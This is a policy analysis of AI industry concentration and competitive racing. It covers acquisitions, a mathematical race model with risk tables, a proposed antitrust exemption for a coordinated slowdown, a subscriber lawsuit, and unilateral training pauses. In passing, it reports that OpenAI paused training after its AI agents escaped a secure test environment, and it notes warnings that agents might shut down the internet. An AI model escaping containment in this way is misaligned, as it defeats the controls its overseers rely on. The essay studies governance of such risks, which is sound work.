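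Independent developers can also check one another's safety claims. When a company reports a new way to detect deception in models, it has tested the method on its own models, and another laboratory needs a comparable model to test whether it works elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. These documents often lack the detail needed to copy a method.

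Her solution depends less on the number of developers than on how much they disclose. Ten secretive laboratories might check each other less than three that published their methods. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that scientists elsewhere can judge it and tell demanding evaluators from friendly ones. These scientists would also weigh speed and safety differently, since a catastrophe would harm them but fast progress would not make them rich. Open-weight models also help, because a university can run many safety experiments on a model a few months behind the best, though it can't test whether the results hold at the frontier.

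### Power in private hands

The broadest objection to concentration would apply even if every model worked as its developer intended. Korinek and Vipra consider what would happen if a company built artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any mental work people can do. The market for such a system could be the entire economy, and they expect that whoever controlled it would also gain unprecedented power over social and political life. Preventing excessive concentration would then guard against that power as well as against high prices.

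They describe this as speculative, and the current market offers only weak evidence for it, because the lead has changed hands too often for any one company to use it in this way. But future leads could last longer, especially if AI speeds up the research of whichever company has the best AI.

OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that a company's own rules would contain such power. In 2023, a nonprofit board whose stated mission was to benefit all of humanity controlled the company. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss Sam Altman, its formal authority was not enough to uphold the decision against opposition from the company's staff and largest investor.

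Some people reply that spreading the technology widely is also dangerous, because each additional holder of a powerful model might misuse it. A government could take control of the leading developers, but this would move the power to another small group. Neither point removes the problem of concentration, but together they mean that the number of developers is a poor measure of safety unless courts, legislatures and the public can restrain whoever is in charge.

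### What happens to safety commitments after a purchase

An AI startup may have a published safety policy, a team that publishes research, and promises to governments or customers. There is little evidence on whether these survive when a large company buys the startup, since none of the acquisition studies tracked safety policies.

DeepMind provides two discouraging examples. Google promised the founders an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014, but never disclosed who sat on it. DeepMind's health business also had a panel of independent reviewers, who published annual reports on its work with British hospitals. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the business. Neither case is strong evidence of what usually happens, and DeepMind continued to publish a great deal of safety research under Google.

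When a startup is bought, the research it has published stays public, but its team may publish less afterwards, just as startups patented less once they had been bought. Acquisitions can also remove tools that other developers use to check their models, as happened with Neptune's monitoring software after OpenAI bought the company.

A reverse acquihire can leave safety commitments with a company that no longer has the staff to carry them out. Inflection signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, two months after almost all of its staff had gone to Microsoft. Microsoft signed the same commitments, so the team still worked under them. If the buyer had not signed, the staff and technology could have moved to a company not bound by the commitments, without anyone breaking them.

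Buying a startup outright can also strengthen oversight. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a startup earning $40 million a year becomes subject to the full duties if a large company buys it and it trains a model above the computing threshold. If the large company only hires the founders, the startup remains exempt, although any large model the founders build for their new employer is covered.

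Researchers could test whether acquisitions affect safety policies by recording AI startups' policies and public commitments before they are sold, checking them again a year later, and comparing the results with similar startups that stayed independent. Competition authorities could also make safety commitments a condition of approving an acquisition, as the European Commission did with commitments on Google's use of Fitbit data, but only where the commitment addressed a harm to competition.

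## Competitive pressure and the dispute over joint slowdowns

Safety work slows developers down. A developer that spends six extra weeks testing a finished model sells it six weeks later, and the engineers and chips doing the tests can't improve the next one. A developer without rivals loses only those weeks of sales, but one with close rivals may lose customers for years, which gives it and its rivals a reason to test less.

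### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

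A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking enough risk.

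Suppose two teams compete and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The team also pays a price, because in the half of cases where it wins, its AI is more likely to fail. That costs ε/2. The two are equal when

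s = μ/(2e).

With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If a third team joins, each team wins a third of the time. The gain from cutting safety stays the same, but the expected harm to the team falls to e/3, because a team that wins less often suffers less often from its own carelessness. All three teams therefore choose s = 1/3, and the risk rises to 67 per cent. For n teams, s is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

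Armstrong and colleagues also examined how teams behave when they know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's choice depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would prefer a 30 per cent chance of success to none. The leader can only prevent this by lowering its safety level to 0.2, so that the second team could not win even if it took no precautions. In general, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

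With e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Weight of capability (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 0% | 0.7% | 14.0% |

The risk falls as capability matters more. It is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams knowing everyone's capability can be safer than each knowing only its own, but ignorance is still safest. A third team usually adds risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams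 in the race.

### The number of racers and the closeness of the race

If every team knows all the capabilities, the number of teams does not affect the risk for a given lead. With e = 1, two equal teams take no precautions, while a leader that is 0.7 ahead of four rivals runs a risk of only 30 per cent. Extra teams increase the average risk in the table because they make a close second more likely. When μ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a quarter with three. If no team knows any of the capabilities, the number of teams determines the risk, and the actual distance between them has no effect because no team can respond to it.

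An acquisition can change either quantity without changing the other. Suppose four developers know that their capabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and call them A, B, C and D. With e = 1, different purchases have these effects:

| Purchase | Developers left | Leader's lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.20 | 80% |
| A buys B and closes it | 3 | 0.40 | 60% |
| A buys D and closes it | 3 | 0.20 | 80% |
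| C buys D and rises to 0.75 | 3 | 0.05 | 95% |
| C buys a startup outside the race and rises to 0.75 | 4 | 0.05 | 95% |

Three of the purchases each leave three developers, but the risk is 60, 80 or 95 per cent depending on who bought whom. Someone who only counted developers would expect all three purchases to have the same effect.

Only the purchase of B makes this race safer, and it is also the purchase a competition authority would be most likely to block. The two purchases by C resemble SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. Such catch-up deals can make the frontier less concentrated, but they tighten the race if the buyer gets close enough to threaten the leader. SpaceX had not gotten that close by November 2026. Removing a racer can be temporary, because the staff of a closed laboratory may start another.

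Catching up may also make the laggard more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to develop less safely. Players also tended to repeat their rival's previous choice, whether safe or unsafe. If companies behave the same way, a purchase that helps a laggard could make it less desperate but make the leader more nervous. The race model leaves out the effect on the laggard, since only the winner's safety matters in it. The experiment's players, however, had far less at stake than a company with billions of dollars invested.

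### What the result depends on

The result depends on there being a single race with a single winner. In 2026, the losers of one round can still sell their current models and compete again with their next ones, and the lead has changed about every seven weeks since early 2024. The assumption of a single race would be more accurate if AI sped up the leader's research so much that nobody could catch up.

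Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a disaster is equally bad for every team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, highlights the second assumption. A company would be more careful than the model predicts if a disaster mainly hurt the company itself, through lawsuits or lost customers, and less careful if it mainly hurt outsiders. Where several companies release powerful models, the one in third place can also do harm, so a large lead protects people less than the formula implies.

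Taken literally, the model predicts very little caution at the end of 2026, when at least three developers were within 60 days of the best AI model. But these developers pay for a good deal of safety work, even if outside reviewers find it inadequate. Perhaps computing power and skill decide the race, so skipping tests gains little, or perhaps the companies don't regard a rival's success as a disaster. They may also have reasons for caution that the model leaves out.

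One such reason is that buyers may reward safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that sell products during the race and share the revenue in proportion to their speed. A developer that ignores safety moves faster, but nobody adopts its product if others find out. Suppose the two share $12 million in each round and a careless developer moves twice as fast as a careful one. Against a careful rival, a developer earns $6 million if it is careful too, or $8 million if it is careless and nobody finds out. If the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent, it earns more on average by being careful.

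Buyers can only punish what they notice, though. A bank will notice if a model leaks its customers' records, but it can't tell whether the developer monitors its unreleased models properly. It also has little reason to pay more to reduce the risk of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. And a developer may accept the risk of exposure if winning the race is worth far more than the sales along the way.

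Even a company without rivals may not be cautious. In the race model, a team with a large enough lead chooses complete safety because it gains nothing from taking risks, but a real company with a secure lead still earns money sooner if it tests less. Suppose a six-month delay would cost such a company $2 billion and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $50 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. The delay would reduce the company's expected accident losses by only $0.5 billion, so the company doesn't delay, even though the delay would reduce the world's expected losses by $10.5 billion.

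*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for future profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Having fewer competitors would weaken the contest but leave the impatience, and a monopolist could still harm the public. The contest still matters, though, and the paper cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed.

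### When rivals can hold back together

If each developer would slow down provided the others did, an agreement could help all of them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when such restraint can last. In its model, two firms choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), while safety research advances at its own rate. When the danger is low, racing is stable and tied firms can't sustain permanent joint restraint. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and restraint are stable, so each firm does what it expects its rival to do.

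Talks between companies could help most in this intermediate range, because a credible promise might be enough to move both firms from one outcome to the other. Firms can also sustain restraint more easily when they care more about the future and when safety research moves faster. But a race is still possible even if safety research almost keeps pace with the fastest possible development.

Hidden capabilities make joint restraint harder to sustain in a model of this kind, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Teams can't easily rely on promises that nobody can check. The lesson from Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest therefore applies to teams racing without an agreement, but teams that want an agreement need to know what the others are doing.

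### The request for an antitrust exemption

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He warned that in as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet. He recognised that talks between competitors about their pace could break antitrust law. He wanted the government to mediate them or at least permit them through a "narrow waiver", according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

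Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

The idea of an exemption had also reached Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the effort took on new significance as the argument over AI safety spread through Washington.

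Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was the first member of the administration to react publicly. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two weeks later, his agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under consumer protection law.

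The administration's later criticism was blunter. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for protecting an established company from newcomers. A broad exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver for safety talks that Amodei had described in his essay. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

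The charge that a joint slowdown would protect the leading AI companies is plausible if the rules also bind newcomers. An expensive licence would keep small developers out, and an antitrust exemption would let the large ones compete less with each other. But the frontier safety laws in California and New York impose their full duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A slowdown that bound only the leaders would weaken their position by giving everyone else time to catch up. The plausibility of the charge therefore largely depends on whether the leading companies want the same limits imposed on the developers behind them.

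Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further than Ferguson by calling the request a ruse, though they accepted that the companies could hold properly structured safety talks.

Unlike the companies, the European Union's competition chief argued that competition itself reduces the risk from AI, although she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about the proposed safety work before judging it.

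Her argument and the race model can both be right, because they can apply to different dangers. Competition helps reduce ordinary faults because customers can switch, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that a single careless release could cause.

### Why a slowdown can count as a restriction of output

Agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under competition law, because customers then pay more or get less for their money. If two oil companies agree to pump less, the price obviously rises. AI companies that agree to slow down may sell as many subscriptions as before, but they hold back better products customers would otherwise have had.

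Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and either can spend $3 billion to bring its next model forward by six months. If only one does so, it takes $5 billion of business from the other. It ends up with $12 billion, and its rival with $5 billion. The rival therefore does the same, and both end up with $7 billion. If they agree to wait, each keeps $10 billion, and customers get the better models six months later.

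Each developer makes $3 billion from the agreement even if the new models are perfectly safe. If the models are dangerous, the agreement may also prevent an accident. A court can't easily use the terms of the deal or the companies' sincere concern about safety to tell which case it is dealing with, since companies can also be sincere about an agreement that profits them.

American courts condemn the most obvious agreements to fix prices or cut output without examining their effects in detail. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to competition. Safety is hard to fit into that test because it is not in itself a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued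 that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

How much an agreement limits competition therefore depends on its details. Developers that share reports of security incidents, or design a common test for dangerous hacking skills, still have an incentive to release better models than their rivals. A joint ban on training above a certain amount of computing power limits competition directly, even if the companies adopt it also for safety. A common test falls somewhere between the two if the developers agree not to release a model until it passes.

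### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Monthly subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini would then get less for their money. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses, and hope to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

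Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

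The plaintiffs do not argue that the safety concerns are fake. They told the court that they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to the Associated Press. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone, and objected to leaving safety to private agreements between profit-making companies.

Proving an agreement may be the hardest part of the plaintiffs' case. Executives can share an opinion about how fast an industry should move without promising each other anything. Altman's reply welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not commit OpenAI to a particular speed. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more because it confirms direct contact between three of the companies. But it does not mention SpaceXAI, and it leaves open whether the three discussed the pace of development or only safety methods. Also, a company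 that wanted to stay within the law would ask for a waiver.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. In the weeks after they sued, the companies kept releasing stronger models, and the leader on the Artificial Analysis index changed twice between 27 October and 17 November. The plaintiffs could reply that progress would otherwise have been even faster, but the difference would be hard to value in money. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses so far, but if the judge lets the case proceed, they could demand the companies' messages and notes from the talks.

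*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that no class had been certified in the case as of 3 October. The four plaintiffs therefore did not yet represent other subscribers. Even a weak case could discourage the companies from talking to each other, since the risk of triple damages grows with the number of subscribers.

### Guidance instead of an exemption

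In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a politically varied group of antitrust specialists whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber did not publish a count, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many specialists hold each view.

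Several specialists thought the ordinary rule of reason could already handle legitimate safety work. They suggested that the companies describe their plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. One specialist recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. Another preferred direct regulation of AI because the developers had shown that their own incentives were not enough.

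A specialist who favoured guidance cited the 1978 engineers' case and doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition. If so, the companies can't count on the rule of reason to protect an agreement whose main effect is to delay better models. A business review letter would only partly solve this, because it states only what the department intends to do, and private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers could still sue. Congress could block such suits with an exemption, but one specialist doubted that it would write a coherent one, and another warned that new technology could make it obsolete. Guidance is easier to correct, though one specialist had little confidence in the present agencies.

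Guidance is probably enough for narrow cooperation, such as sharing incident reports. Companies that agreed to a firm limit on development would be much safer with a law, which could also bind developers that refused to join.

### What one company can do alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, so a developer can slow down on its own without violating the law. In late September, for example, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had escaped from a secure test environment.

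On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger AI.

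In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay. The figure comes from a model, not from observation, but a small effect is easy to believe because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals have not stopped.

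A six-week delay by Anthropic would do very little to slow the whole frontier, and the harm to Anthropic could be much larger than the gain in time. Given how often the lead has changed hands recently, six weeks could be long enough to lose it. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its own security, which would make its next model safer whatever its rivals do.

A joint six-week stop by every developer near the frontier, covering smaller research too, might delay dangerous capabilities by up to six weeks, or 14 to 21 times the estimated effect of Anthropic's delay. An agreement between only the four companies named in *Buist* would achieve less, because it would not bind Moonshot, whose best model was about three months behind in December. Moonshot might still slow down somewhat if it depends on distilling American models, as American agencies allege, since it would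 have no newer ones to distill.
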